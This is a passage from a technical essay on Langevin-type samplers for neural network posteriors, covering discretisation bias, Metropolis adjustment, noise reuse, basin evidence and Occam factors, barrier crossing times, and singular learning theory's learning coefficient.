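For the bowl with a million directions, this bound is 60, while the true distance is 2.6 and a typical sample lies 100 from the minimum. No bound can improve on this dependence on h and p, because Gaussian targets attain it. The theorem answers Wibisono's 2018 question of whether one could prove a bias proportional to h assuming only upper and lower limits on the curvature. Earlier proofs under these assumptions gave √h. Pedrotti and Whalley improve this to h by showing that the errors of successive steps largely cancel, so their sum over k steps grows as √k rather than k.

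Neither theorem applies to a network with a hidden layer. The loss of such a network is not convex, and its curvature is unbounded over parameter space, because the curvature in one layer's weights grows with the size of the next layer's weights.

### When the error stays local

Under the bounds for the whole distribution, the step must shrink as the dimension grows, but practitioners of molecular simulation have long ignored this. Chen and colleagues note that simulations with up to billions of atoms use steps of several femtoseconds whatever the size of the system. Their explanation is that practitioners care about quantities that involve only a few variables, and that the bias spreads evenly over the coordinates, which they call "delocalization of bias".

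Their theorems concern the distribution of any K coordinates out of p. If the target is Gaussian, or if the cost is strongly convex and each variable interacts directly with only a few others, a step of order 1/K keeps the error of these K coordinates bounded, up to logarithms of p. The proof for sparse interactions tracks errors as they spread from a variable to its neighbours and beyond, and uses the fact that the pull towards the minimum damps them before they travel far.

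They also give a counterexample. The target is p independent copies of a lopsided one-dimensional distribution, and ULA gets the mean of each copy wrong by δ. Suppose the coordinates are rotated so that the first new one is the sum of all the old ones divided by √p. The errors all have the same sign, so they add up, and the mean of the new coordinate is wrong by √p × δ. With δ = 0.001 and a million dimensions, the error is 1, although the spread of the coordinate is no larger than before. This can't happen with a Gaussian, because ULA gets every mean right.

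Durmus and Eberle (2023), in *Asymptotic bias of inexact Markov Chain Monte Carlo methods in high dimension*, reach a related conclusion by changing the distance used to measure the error. If interactions between coordinates are limited, an average over coordinates, such as the mean of some function of each weight, stays accurate at a step size that does not depend on p. A function that can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of Euclidean distance needs a step size of order 1/√p. They consider the second kind of function more common in Bayesian statistics and machine learning.

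Two later papers extend this result. *A Hierarchical Entropy Method for the Delocalization of Bias* (Lacker and Zhou, 2025) bounds the KL divergence of any K coordinates by a constant times hK, with no logarithm of the dimension. It weakens the conditions by replacing convexity with a log-Sobolev inequality and a similar condition on the distribution of some variables given the others. It also allows each variable to interact with all the others, provided the total strength of the interactions is small enough. *Delocalization of Bias in Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Underdamped Langevin* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the effect to samplers with momentum, for which about √K integration steps are enough instead of K.

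A fully connected network doesn't obviously fit either description. Each weight interacts with all the weights in the neighbouring layers, and there is no reason to think that these interactions are weak in total. The network's output also depends on all of its weights at once, like the rotated coordinate in the counterexample. The linear model above avoids this problem only because it is Gaussian. For a real network, changing the step size tests whether predictions are still accurate when individual weights look fine.

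### Metropolis adjustment

The classical way to remove the bias is to treat each ULA step as a proposal. Let w be the current point, w′ the proposed one, and q(w → w′) the Gaussian density with which ULA proposes w′ from w. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, or MALA, accepts the proposal with probability min(1, r), where

r = exp(C(w) − C(w′)) × q(w′ → w) / q(w → w′)

at T = 1. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays at w and counts w as a sample again. The rule enforces detailed balance, so the posterior is exactly the chain's long-run distribution at any step size.

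The price is that the chain may stop moving. In a quadratic bowl the ratio simplifies to

log r = −(h/4) (‖∇C(w′)‖² − ‖∇C(w)‖²)

so the test penalises moves to points with a larger gradient. Once the chain has settled, the average of log r is −¼ Σ(aᵢh)³, summed over the directions. For a million directions at ah = 0.1 this is −250, and the chain practically never moves. To accept about half of the proposals, ah must drop to about 0.015. With 785 directions, as in Smith and Le's smallest experiment, 0.17 would do. Because of the cube, a few sharp directions matter far more than a great many flat ones, which makes the prospects for a network better than its parameter count suggests.

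The start of the chain is a worse problem, because people usually start a sampler from trained weights, which are near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero. Every proposal from there has a larger gradient, and log r is about −½ Σ(aᵢh)². With a million directions at ah = 0.015, the chance of leaving the minimum is about e^(−112) per attempt. A step size that works at equilibrium therefore leaves the chain stuck at the minimum, and ah has to be about ten times smaller to get it moving. These two estimates agree with the scalings that Chen and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper, where the step shrinks as p^(−1/3) at equilibrium and as p^(−1/2) away from it.

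MALA needs fewer steps than ULA to reach high accuracy. For a strongly convex cost function, Lu cites a proof that MALA needs on the order of κ√p steps if it starts from a distribution already close to the posterior, and that greater accuracy multiplies this by only a logarithmic factor. ULA needs a smaller step size to become more accurate, so its number of steps grows as a power of the accuracy. MALA also needs the exact value of C(w′). With full-batch gradients this adds almost no computation, since software computes C(w′) on the way to the gradient. With minibatches it would need a pass through the whole training set at every step, which removes the reason for using minibatches.

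Chok considers an unadjusted sampler reasonable when the computation needed for the correction outweighs the harm from the bias, and gives predictions from Bayesian neural networks as an example.

### Reusing the noise

A change of one line removes most of the bias without any test. The Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme replaces the fresh noise in each step with the average of the fresh noise and the noise from the step before:

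w ← w − h∇C(w) + √(2Th) (ξ_old + ξ_new)/2

It computes one gradient per step, like ULA, and the only extra cost is the memory for one noise vector.

In the bowl, the long-run variance of w is exactly T/a for every step size below 2/a. To check this, let y be w minus √(Th/2) ξ_new, the latest draw's contribution. Each step multiplies y by 1 − ah and adds independent noise of variance (Th/2)(2 − ah)², so the long-run variance of y is T/a − Th/2. The newest noise is independent of y and has variance Th/2, so adding it back gives T/a. At h = 0.019 the variance in the steep bowl is therefore correct, whereas ULA's is twenty times too large.

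*On the long-time integration of stochastic gradient systems* (Leimkuhler, Matthews and Tretyakov, 2014) shows that the scheme's error in averages is still proportional to h at any finite time, but that the coefficient of h decays exponentially with time, leaving a long-run error proportional to h². The result holds for a cost with bounded higher derivatives and enough pull towards the centre, even if the cost isn't convex. In a basin of a non-convex cost, the scheme therefore also loses the bias against sharp minima that is proportional to h. It keeps the hard limit at 2/h, because the gradient step still overshoots.

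Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler–Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error*, prove the first bound on the mean squared error of averages over a single run of the Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme. With exact gradients, the squared bias falls as h⁴, up to logarithmic factors, compared with h² for ULA. The bound requires the negative log density of the target distribution to be strongly convex outside some ball, but allows several minima inside it. If the step size is chosen to balance the bias against the random error of a finite run, reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold takes about 300 times as many steps, compared with 1,000 times as many for ULA. Minibatch gradients bring back an error proportional to h, though a larger batch reduces it.

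Given this, it is a little surprising that ULA remains the standard choice. Chok attributes this to ULA being easier to analyse and to combine with a Metropolis test. The other method reuses noise, so each step depends on the previous step as well as the current point, and the simple acceptance formula does not apply.

### Shrinking steps and rescaled directions

If h decreases during the run, the bias vanishes in the limit. The sum of the steps must still grow without bound, or the chain stops moving before it has explored the bowl. *Langevin Quasi-Monte Carlo* gives the best schedule as h proportional to k^(−1/3) at step k, with each sample weighted by its step size. The mean squared error after n steps then falls as n^(−2/3), the same rate as for the best fixed step size. *(Non-) asymptotic properties of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2015) notes the same agreement, up to a constant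 factor, and calls it unexpected. Decreasing h therefore removes the need to fix the run length in advance, but it doesn't shorten the run.

For example, a run of a million steps that starts at h = 0.01 ends at h = 0.0001, where the excess variance in the steep bowl is 0.5%. The run covers a total time of about 150, which gives about 75 independent samples of a direction with a = 1 and about 0.75 of a sample of a direction with a = 0.01.

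Preconditioning addresses the gap between steep and shallow directions, which the schedule leaves unchanged, by giving each direction its own step size and matching noise. If one multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix M and draws the noise with covariance 2ThM, the continuous dynamics still samples the posterior. With M equal to the inverse Hessian, all directions of the bowl have an effective curvature of 1 and relax at the same rate, and a step of 0.1 gives each of them 5% excess variance. Chok finds the full matrix impractical above roughly a thousand dimensions and suggests a diagonal or block-diagonal approximation there. A matrix fitted to one minimum can also be badly wrong for another, which limits its use in a sampler meant to move between minima.

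## A narrow deep minimum and a wide shallow one: where the samples go

A basin's evidence depends on its width as well as its depth, so a wide minimum can receive most of the samples even if it fits the training data slightly worse than a narrow one.

### Depth times width

Let R be the basin of one minimum. At T = 1 the sampler's long-run density is exp(−C(w)) divided by its integral over the whole space, so the probability of finding the parameters in R is

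P(w in R) = ∫_R exp(−C(w)) dw / ∫ exp(−C(w)) dw

Multiplying both integrals by (λ/2π)^(p/2), the constant in front of the Gaussian prior, turns the upper one into the basin's evidence and the lower one into the total evidence. The probability of a basin is therefore its share of the total evidence. This is Smith and Le's full proof. It assumes only that the sampler has reached its long-run distribution, and nothing about the shape of the cost.

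To estimate the evidence of a basin, the Laplace approximation replaces the cost with a quadratic bowl that has the same minimum w₀ and the same curvatures a₁, …, a_p there. Along a direction with curvature a, the integral of exp(−au²/2) is √(2π/a). The prior's constant contributes √(λ/2π) for each direction, so

evidence of the basin ≈ exp(−C(w₀)) × √(λ/a₁) × … × √(λ/a_p)

The first factor measures the depth of the minimum. The product of the square roots is the Occam factor, named after Occam's razor. Along each direction, the posterior has standard deviation 1/√a and the prior has 1/√λ, so each square root is the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. The Occam factor is therefore roughly the fraction of the prior that is still plausible after seeing the data. When Smith and Le apply the formula away from a minimum, they leave out directions where a < λ, because the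 ratio of widths would exceed one and could not be a fraction of the prior.

*Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) divides the evidence slightly differently, into the likelihood of the best fit and an Occam factor that includes the prior density at the peak. The weight-decay term is then part of the Occam factor instead of the depth, but the product is the same.

MacKay illustrates the idea with the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. One rule adds 4 each time. Another computes the next number from the previous one, x, as −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11. Both reproduce the sequence exactly, so their minima are equally deep. If the first number and the increment could each have been any whole number from −50 to 50, the adding rule has 101² possible settings, of which one fits, so its evidence is about 0.0001. The cubic rule has three fractions to set, and under a similar prior its evidence is 2.5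 × 10⁻¹². If the two rules have equal prior probabilities, the odds in favour of adding are about forty million to one.

The split into fit and complexity is only as accurate as the Laplace approximation. *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (2019) calls MacKay's decomposition suggestive and warns that the approximation can perform poorly in practice. For neural networks, *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that the approximation captures only one of the posterior's many peaks, and that the curvature at the top of that peak may describe even the region around it poorly. The approximation also fails when a minimum has directions with no curvature, as many network minima do. These problems don't affect the proof, which uses the exact integrals.

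### Two minima in one dimension

Take a model with one parameter and two minima. Only differences in cost matter, so we can set the cost of the deeper minimum, A, to zero.

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the minimum | 0 | 1 |
| Curvature | 10,000 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of samples in the basin | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Height of the peak, exp(−C) | 1 | 0.37 |
| Integral of exp(−C) over the basin | 0.025 | 0.092 |
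| Share of samples | 21% | 79% |

A is the minimiser, and its posterior density is 2.7 times that of B. But B's basin is ten times as wide, so B receives 3.7 times as many samples as A.

With λ = 1, specifying the parameter takes 6.6 bits at A, where it must be accurate to about one part in a hundred of its prior range, and 3.3 bits at B, where one part in ten is enough. B's worse fit adds 1.4 bits, so B still takes 1.9 bits fewer in total, which corresponds to the factor of 3.7.

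At a temperature T other than one, the heights of the peaks are exp(−C/T), and both widths scale by the same factor √T. The ratio of B's mass to A's is then 10 exp(−1/T). It equals 1 at T ≈ 0.43 (1/ln 10), and a posterior colder than that gives most of its samples to A, the deeper minimum, even though B is wider. At T = 0.1, only about one sample in 2,200 comes from B.

Physicists describe the same competition with the free energy of a basin, which is −T times the logarithm of its integral. The basin with the lowest free energy holds the most samples. A lower loss reduces the free energy, and so does a wider basin, because it has more entropy. Helias and colleagues attribute the sudden changes in some networks during learning to this competition between energy and entropy.

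Width matters much more in higher dimensions. Suppose A and B have ten parameters and A's curvature is again 100 times B's in every direction. B's basin is then ten times as wide in each direction, so its volume is 10¹⁰ times as large. Since ln 10¹⁰ ≈ 23, B holds more of the posterior than A as long as its cost is less than 23 higher. The switch between basins also becomes more abrupt. With a cost gap of 20, B's share rises from 12% to 88% as T goes from 0.8 to 0.95. In the one-dimensional example, the same change requires raising T from 0.23 to 3.

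In a network with a million weights, a basin that is 2.3% wider than another in every direction has a volume about 10,000 orders of magnitude larger. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) reports volume differences at least this large between minima that generalise well and minima that generalise badly on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, although the basins do not look dramatically different in plots. The Occam factors themselves are tiny. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that the initialisation distribution of Pythia 31M, a small language model, has a one in 10 to the power of 360 million chance of producing a network that behaves almost identically to the trained one. Their method tends to underestimate such probabilities, often by a lot, but the probability would still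 be tiny after any plausible correction.

### Which basin the truth is in

So far we have explained where samples go, but not why they should predict well. For that, we assume, as we did for the single bowl, that the true parameter comes from the prior and the labels from the model. The true parameter is then in B with probability 0.79.

The minimiser is always in A, so it is in the wrong basin 79% of the time. A posterior sample is in the wrong basin with probability 2 × 0.786 × 0.214 = 0.34, since either the truth is in B and the sample in A, or the reverse. If we always choose B, the basin with the larger evidence, we are wrong 21% of the time.

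A sample also scatters within its basin. The table below gives the expected squared error in the parameter from both sources, assuming the two minima are a distance of 1 apart.

| Choice of parameter | Chance of the wrong basin | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Minimiser of the cost (A) | 79% | 0.79 |
| One posterior sample | 34% | 0.35 |
| Minimum of the basin with the largest evidence (B) | 21% | 0.22 |
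| Posterior average | not in a basin | 0.18 |

The sample's error is still exactly twice the posterior average's, but the minimiser's is now 4.5 times the average's. Scatter adds only 0.008 to the sample's error, while the better choice of basin reduces it by 0.45.

The minimum of B is a better single choice than a sample, which is sometimes in A by chance. But finding that minimum requires knowing the evidence of each basin.

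Let q be the share of the posterior in B, d the distance between the minima, and v the average variance within a basin, weighted by the basins' shares. The sample's expected error is lower than the minimiser's if

q(2q − 1)d² > v

If q is below one half, the left side is negative and the sample does worse. So with two basins, a sample can beat the minimiser only when the minimiser's basin holds less than half of the posterior. With more basins, the sample's chance of being in the right one is the sum of the squares of the basins' posterior shares, and the minimiser's chance is the share of its own basin.

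With many parameters, the scatter is no longer negligible. If each basin has 50 effective parameters, uncertainty within the basin adds about 50 to the minimiser's total squared error on 1,000 new inputs and about 100 to a sample's, in units of the label noise variance. Being in the wrong basin adds a further error Δ. Using the probabilities above, the minimiser's expected error is 0.79Δ + 50 and the sample's is 0.34Δ + 100, excluding label noise. The sample is better if Δ is more than about 111, or 11% of the error of 1,000 due to label noise. If the two basins' predictions differ by less than that, the sample's extra scatter adds more error than its better chance of being in the right basin removes.

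The training data further restrict Δ. If the networks in the two basins also disagreed by 111 on the 1,000 training inputs, the training loss would be about 55 units lower in the true basin on average. Unless a difference in width cancelled this, one basin would hold nearly all of the posterior, and the minimiser would usually be in it too. So the sample has an advantage only if the networks nearly agree on the training inputs but disagree on new ones. This is most likely when the network is flexible and there are few training examples.

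More data removes sampling's advantage over minimisation. The cost gap between two minima that make different predictions grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, while the ratio of their widths stays about the same. With ten times as many examples and the same gap per example, A's lead would grow from 1 to 10, and B's share would fall to 0.05%. If the truth is in B, the gap will eventually reverse, making B both deeper and wider than A. In either case the minimiser and the samples end up in the same basin, where a sample can only do worse than the minimiser.

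Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, observed that the ranking of minima by volume changes as data are added. They trained networks on different fractions of standard image datasets. To estimate the volume around each solution, they measured how far they could move from it in 500 random directions before the training loss on a small subset exceeded 0.1. When they measured volume with that subset's loss, the network trained on the subset alone had the largest volume, and the networks trained on more data had smaller volumes but much higher test accuracy. When the loss included more data, volumes almost always shrank, but those of the solutions with poor test accuracy shrank faster.

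The networks trained on more data had access to information that the subset does not contain, so this result need not count against choosing the widest basin. Fan and colleagues compare such solutions to needles in a haystack, since the subset's landscape also contains many sharp minima that generalise badly, and the subset provides no way to tell them apart. If the posterior is spread over many small basins, the truth will usually be in one that was individually improbable. Fan and colleagues also found exceptions on two small tasks, where the solution from the subset had a smaller volume than those from more data. They suggest that many small minima may together occupy more volume than one large one.

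A wrong prior is a more serious problem, because a basin's share of the posterior is then no longer the probability that the truth is in it. The figures of 79%, 34% and 21% can't then be read as such probabilities. Nothing guarantees that a Gaussian prior on a network's weights is even approximately right.

### Rescaled weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known objection to explanations based on width. It considers networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So multiplying all the weights of one layer by α and dividing those of the next layer by α leaves the network's function unchanged.

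With α = 10, the loss becomes 100 times less curved along the first layer's weights and 100 times more curved along the second's. Choosing α suitably makes the largest curvature as large as one likes without changing the test error. Dinh and colleagues also show that, for a network with one hidden layer, every minimum except trivial ones lies in a connected region of nearly constant loss with infinite volume, so these minima are all equally flat if flatness is measured by that volume.

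Smith and Le reply that the evidence depends on the curvature relative to the prior. Suppose we change the units of a parameter so that its value becomes 10 times larger. The curvature a falls by a factor of 100, and so does the precision λ that expresses the same prior belief, so the Occam factor √(λ/a) doesn't change. Keeping the old λ would mean using a different model.

One can also read the objection as moving to another point in the same parameter space, with the prior fixed. The new point computes the same function but has a different weight-decay penalty. If λ = 25 and both layers have a squared norm of 10, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's raises the penalty by 281. Scaling by α = 10 instead of 2 raises it by about 12,000. So the very sharp point lies far up the side of a basin that also contains the balanced version of the network, rather than at a minimum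 of the loss plus penalty, and the evidence already counts both points. Volume measured under a Gaussian prior is also finite, because the prior's total mass is one. Scherlis and Belrose measure neighbourhoods with the initialisation distribution for this reason, after finding real networks whose neighbourhoods had infinite ordinary volume.

The reply works for the exact evidence but not fully for the Laplace approximation, as Smith and Le acknowledge in a footnote. For example, a positive parameter w might have the unnormalised posterior density w²e^(−w). The exact integral is 2, and the Laplace approximation in w gives 1.919. If we use log w as the parameter and transform the density correctly, the exact integral is still 2, but the approximation gives 1.945. The two estimates differ by only 1.4%, but with 1,000 independent parameters of this kind they differ by a factor of almost a million.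 A comparison of two basins based on curvatures at their minima can therefore depend on the parameterisation, particularly if the basins are lopsided.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace such inconsistencies to the definition of distance between parameters. Every measure of width depends on one, and people usually assume it is Euclidean without saying so. If the definition is transformed along with the parameters, the measure becomes invariant. Sampling also has to account for the change of variable. Adding ordinary Gaussian noise to log w while using the untransformed cost gives samples from a different distribution, because the cost needs an extra term for how the change of variable stretches space.

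### Counting the copies

Swapping hidden units produces copies of a minimum that all give the same predictions, so a sampler does not need to visit every copy. But we must count the copies when we compare one kind of minimum with another. If A came in four copies in the example above and B in only one, the sampler would be at an A-type minimum 52% of the time.

If all minima had the same number of copies, the number would cancel when we compare them. A minimum with a layer of 800 distinct units has 800! copies, or about e⁴⁵⁵². If weight decay has shrunk all the weights of 400 of the units to zero at another minimum, swapping two of those units changes nothing, so that minimum has only 800!/400! copies. Counting alone therefore favours the first minimum, which has the more complicated network, by a factor of about e²⁰⁰⁰.

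This effect is large but much smaller than that of width. Smith and Le's network for handwritten digits has 800 hidden units and about 636,000 parameters. A basin that is 0.7% wider in every direction is favoured by a factor of about e⁴⁵⁰⁰, which is as large as the effect of all 800! copies. The 400 units in the example have 318,000 weights. If using these units makes the curvature along each weight just twice λ, the Occam factor falls by a factor of e^110,000.

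We can avoid counting by adding up the evidence of all the parameter settings that compute the same function. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) does this, replacing the usual loss with a likelihood of one for functions that classify every training example correctly and zero for all others. The posterior probability of a function that fits is then its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all functions that fit. The depth of a minimum no longer matters, and the sum automatically includes rescaled and permuted versions of the network.

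### Crossing the barrier

All these proportions are for a sampler that has crossed between basins many times. The time this takes depends mainly on the cost at the top of the barrier between them. In one dimension, Kramers' formula gives the average time that Langevin dynamics takes to get from A to B. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its derivations. If the top has cost C_top and curvature −b, the formula is

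τ(A to B) ≈ 2π / √(a_A b) × exp((C_top − C_A)/T)

where a_A and C_A are the curvature and cost at A. The approximation is good when the barrier is high compared with T. To reach the top, the noise has to push the parameter uphill against the gradient for long enough, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the height. A sharp minimum is quicker to leave than a wide one behind the same barrier, because the parameter moves back and forth faster and so has more chances to cross.

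For the trip from B to A, the curvature and cost at B replace those at A. Dividing one time by the other, the barrier's height and curvature cancel:

τ(B to A) / τ(A to B) = √(a_A/a_B) × exp(−(C_B − C_A)/T)

At T = 1, the sampler takes 3.7 times as long to leave B as to leave A, so it is at B 79% of the time. This factor of 3.7 is the ratio of the evidences. The barrier affects only how long the proportions take to emerge.

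The next table gives the average times for the two-minimum example at T = 1, with b = 100. The step size is 0.00001, which keeps the variance at A within about 5% of its correct value, and the computer takes 1,000 steps per second.

| Cost at the top of the barrier | Steps from A to B | Computing time from A to B | Computing time from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 million | 4 hours | 14 hours |
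| 20 | 300 billion | 10 years | 36 years |
| 50 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10¹⁴ years | 4 × 10¹⁴ years |

With 50,000 training examples, a barrier of 50 raises the mean loss per example by only 0.001. This rise would be hard to see on a plot of the training loss, but a sampler at T = 1 would in effect never cross the barrier in this example.

Berglund cites a proof that escape times follow an exponential distribution when the temperature is low, so a run a tenth as long as the average escape time has about a 10% chance of leaving its basin. The other 90% of runs stay in their starting basin but look fully converged there, because the parameter relaxes in B in a time of 0.01. The share of runs in each basin then reflects the distribution of starting points, not the evidence. Starting several runs from different points can reveal this problem, since they will disagree about averages on which converged runs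 would agree.

Barriers still matter when there are many parameters. A posterior sample has an energy about p/2 above the minimum, which is far higher than most barriers. But this excess is spread over all directions, about half a unit in each, while crossing a barrier requires its full height in the one direction that leads over it.

The many-dimensional formula, which Berglund says was first fully proved in 2004, also includes the widths of the basin and the pass in every direction other than the direction of crossing. A wide pass is easier to find, so the average crossing time is shorter. If the pass is twice as wide as the basin in each of ten other directions, the time falls by a factor of about 1,000. If it is half as wide in each, the time rises by the same factor. The crossing time between two trained networks therefore depends on more than the height of the barrier, and with a million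 directions a small difference in width could matter more than the height.

Adding momentum changes the factor in front of the exponential in the expected crossing time, but the time still depends exponentially on the barrier height. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) treats this case. Scherlis and Belrose conclude that Langevin sampling with minibatch gradients gives the Bayesian proportions in principle, but only with "unrealistically long mixing times". The mixing time is how long a sampler needs to forget its starting point.

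Raising the temperature for part of the run makes barrier crossings much more frequent. Ye, Zhu and Mantiuk (2017), in *Langevin Dynamics with Continuous Tempering for Training Deep Neural Networks*, let the temperature vary automatically between 1 and a maximum, about 6.7 in one setting. At that maximum, a barrier of 50 is as hard to cross as a barrier of 7.5 at T = 1. Only the part of the run spent at T = 1, about 27% in this setting, gives posterior samples. They use the sampler mainly to find a wide basin, then switch to ordinary optimisation to find the minimum inside it.

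## A valley with a flat floor: evidence when the curvature is zero

The Laplace approximation divides by the curvature along every direction, but neural networks often have directions with zero curvature. A model with two parameters is enough to show how the approximation then fails.

### Two crossing lines

Let a network predict w₁w₂x for an input x. It has a single hidden unit, with weight w₁ going in and w₂ coming out. Suppose the true output is zero, so the labels are pure noise of variance 1, and x² averages 1. The expected loss per example then exceeds its minimum by

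K = ½(w₁w₂)²

K is zero wherever either weight is zero, so the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. On the line w₂ = 0, the loss has curvature w₁² across the valley and zero curvature along it. The valley therefore widens towards the origin, where every second derivative is zero.

With zero curvature in both directions, the Laplace formula gives infinite evidence at the crossing. Including the prior's own curvature makes the answer finite but not right. Both factors √(λ/a) become 1, as if the data ruled out nothing. With 10,000 examples and λ = 1, the exact integral of exp(−NK) over the prior is 0.043. (This uses the expected loss in place of the training loss. Label noise changes the evidence by a random factor that does not grow with N.)

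Larger networks have many such flat regions, and *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) lists several. If all the weights into a unit are zero, or the unit is a ReLU that never switches on, its outgoing weights can take any value without changing the output. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

### The volume near the bottom

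Without curvature, one can still measure how much of the prior lies near the bottom. Take a uniform prior on the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. K is below a threshold ε when |w₁w₂| is below δ = √(2ε). By symmetry, one quarter of the square is enough. For w₁ between 0 and δ, every w₂ qualifies, which contributes δ. For larger w₁, w₂ must be below δ/w₁, and integrating that from δ to 1 contributes δ log(1/δ). The fraction of the square with excess loss below ε is therefore

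δ (1 + log(1/δ)), with δ = √(2ε)

An ordinary bowl with K = ½(w₁² + w₂²) has a disc of area 2πε instead, out of a total of 4.

| Excess loss below | Crossing lines | Ordinary bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 42% | 1.6% |
| 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.016% |
| 0.000001 | 1.1% | 0.00016% |

In each row, the value for the bowl falls by a factor of 100, and the value for the crossing lines falls by a factor of about 6 or 7. The logarithm appears because the valley widens as w₁ approaches 0. The stretch of w₁ from 0.01 to 0.1 is a tenth as long as the stretch from 0.1 to 1, but ten times as wide on average, so it contributes the same area.

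The factor exp(−NK) is close to 1 for parameters with K well below 1/N and close to 0 for those with K well above it, so the evidence is roughly the volume at ε = 1/N. This is of order N^(−1/2) log N for the crossing lines and N^(−1) for the bowl. At N = 10,000 these are about 0.09 and 0.0001, up to constants, and the exact integrals are 0.066 and 0.00016, a ratio of about 420. At a million examples the ratio is about 6,000. It grows with the data, whereas the ratio of widths of two ordinary minima with the same number of parameters stays fixed.

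### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes such minima in general. For any analytic loss, the volume with excess loss below ε behaves for small ε like

V(ε) ≈ c ε^Λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. (Most authors write λ for the learning coefficient, but here λ is already the weight decay strength.) An ordinary minimum with p parameters has Λ = p/2 and m = 1. Where the lines cross, Λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Elsewhere on the lines, Λ is still 1/2, but m = 1.

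Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient locally, by counting only parameters in a small ball around one minimum. They also interpret the coefficient Λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small tolerance is halved.

When the excess loss is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, and the volume element is proportional to u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) and so on, the coefficient Λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. For the crossing lines, both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so both give 1/2. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, the numbers are 1/2 and 1/4, so Λ = 1/4. The ordinary bowl w₁² + w₂² is a sum, but substituting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), with area element u du dv. That gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the expected p/2.

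A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable coordinates always exist, though they can be very hard to find. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. For large networks, exact values are known only for special families.

A smooth, invertible change of variables stretches volumes by a factor that is bounded above and below, so it changes c but not Λ or m. The rescaling trick of Dinh and colleagues can therefore make a minimum's curvature as large as one likes without changing the learning coefficient Λ.

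Watanabe's general formula puts the pieces together. As *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) states it, with w₀ the best parameters and L the mean training loss,

−log evidence = N L(w₀) + Λ log N − (m − 1) log log N + a remainder that does not grow with N

For an ordinary minimum the second term is (p/2) log N, which matches the Laplace approximation, where each of the p curvatures grows in proportion to N. For the crossing lines, the formula gives evidence of order N^(−1/2) log N, the same as the result above.

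According to Lau and colleagues, the formula requires that the parameters lie in a bounded region, that all optimal parameters make the same predictions, and that the loss not fluctuate too much from example to example near the optimum. These conditions hold if the network can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for real data.

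The same coefficient also governs test error. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, cite Watanabe's result that the generalisation error in Bayesian learning is Λ/N to leading order. For the crossing lines, that is half the error two ordinary parameters would give. This is the best theoretical reason so far to expect regions with large evidence to predict well, at least when they fit the data equally well and the model can represent the true distribution.

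A minimum with a small learning coefficient Λ can compute a complicated function, so samples that favour such minima need not favour simple functions. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸ times the identity function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. If the truth is the identity function, Λ is 1/2. If it is the lookup table, Λ is 1/16, because the output barely changes as w moves away from 0. The lookup table is therefore easier for this model to learn. Whether networks prefer simple functions depends on how their weights map to functions, and the coefficient only measures the result of that mapping.

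### How more data changes the preferred region

Suppose region A fits slightly better than region B but has a larger learning coefficient. Ignoring multiplicities and constants, the log odds of a posterior sample being in B are

(Λ_A − Λ_B) log N − N (L_B − L_A)

The first term favours the more degenerate region and grows slowly. The second favours the better fit and grows in proportion to the data. Suppose A's mean loss is lower by 0.001 and its coefficient is higher by 50. With 10,000 examples, the two terms are 460 and 10, so almost every sample comes from B. The terms balance at about 670,000 examples, and beyond that samples favour A. The switch is sharp, since near the balance 1% more data multiplies the odds of A over B by about 500.

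If two regions fit equally well, the second term vanishes and the odds in favour of the region with the smaller coefficient keep growing as a power of N. *Patterning* (2026) calls this "internal model selection". This qualifies the earlier conclusion that a difference in loss eventually outweighs the ratio of widths, which is fixed for two ordinary minima. Between degenerate minima the ratio can change with N, and when the losses are equal it determines which region the samples favour.

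The remainder in Watanabe's formula stays bounded as N grows, but it can be enormous in a large network. In the earlier example, a basin 2.3% wider in each of a million directions had about e^22,700 times the volume, whatever the value of N. At 50,000 examples, a difference in Λ would have to be about 2,100 to match that, which corresponds to 4,200 ordinary parameters. So for networks with many more weights than training examples, the learning coefficient is not obviously the main factor in which region samples favour.

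### Measuring the coefficient with a sampler

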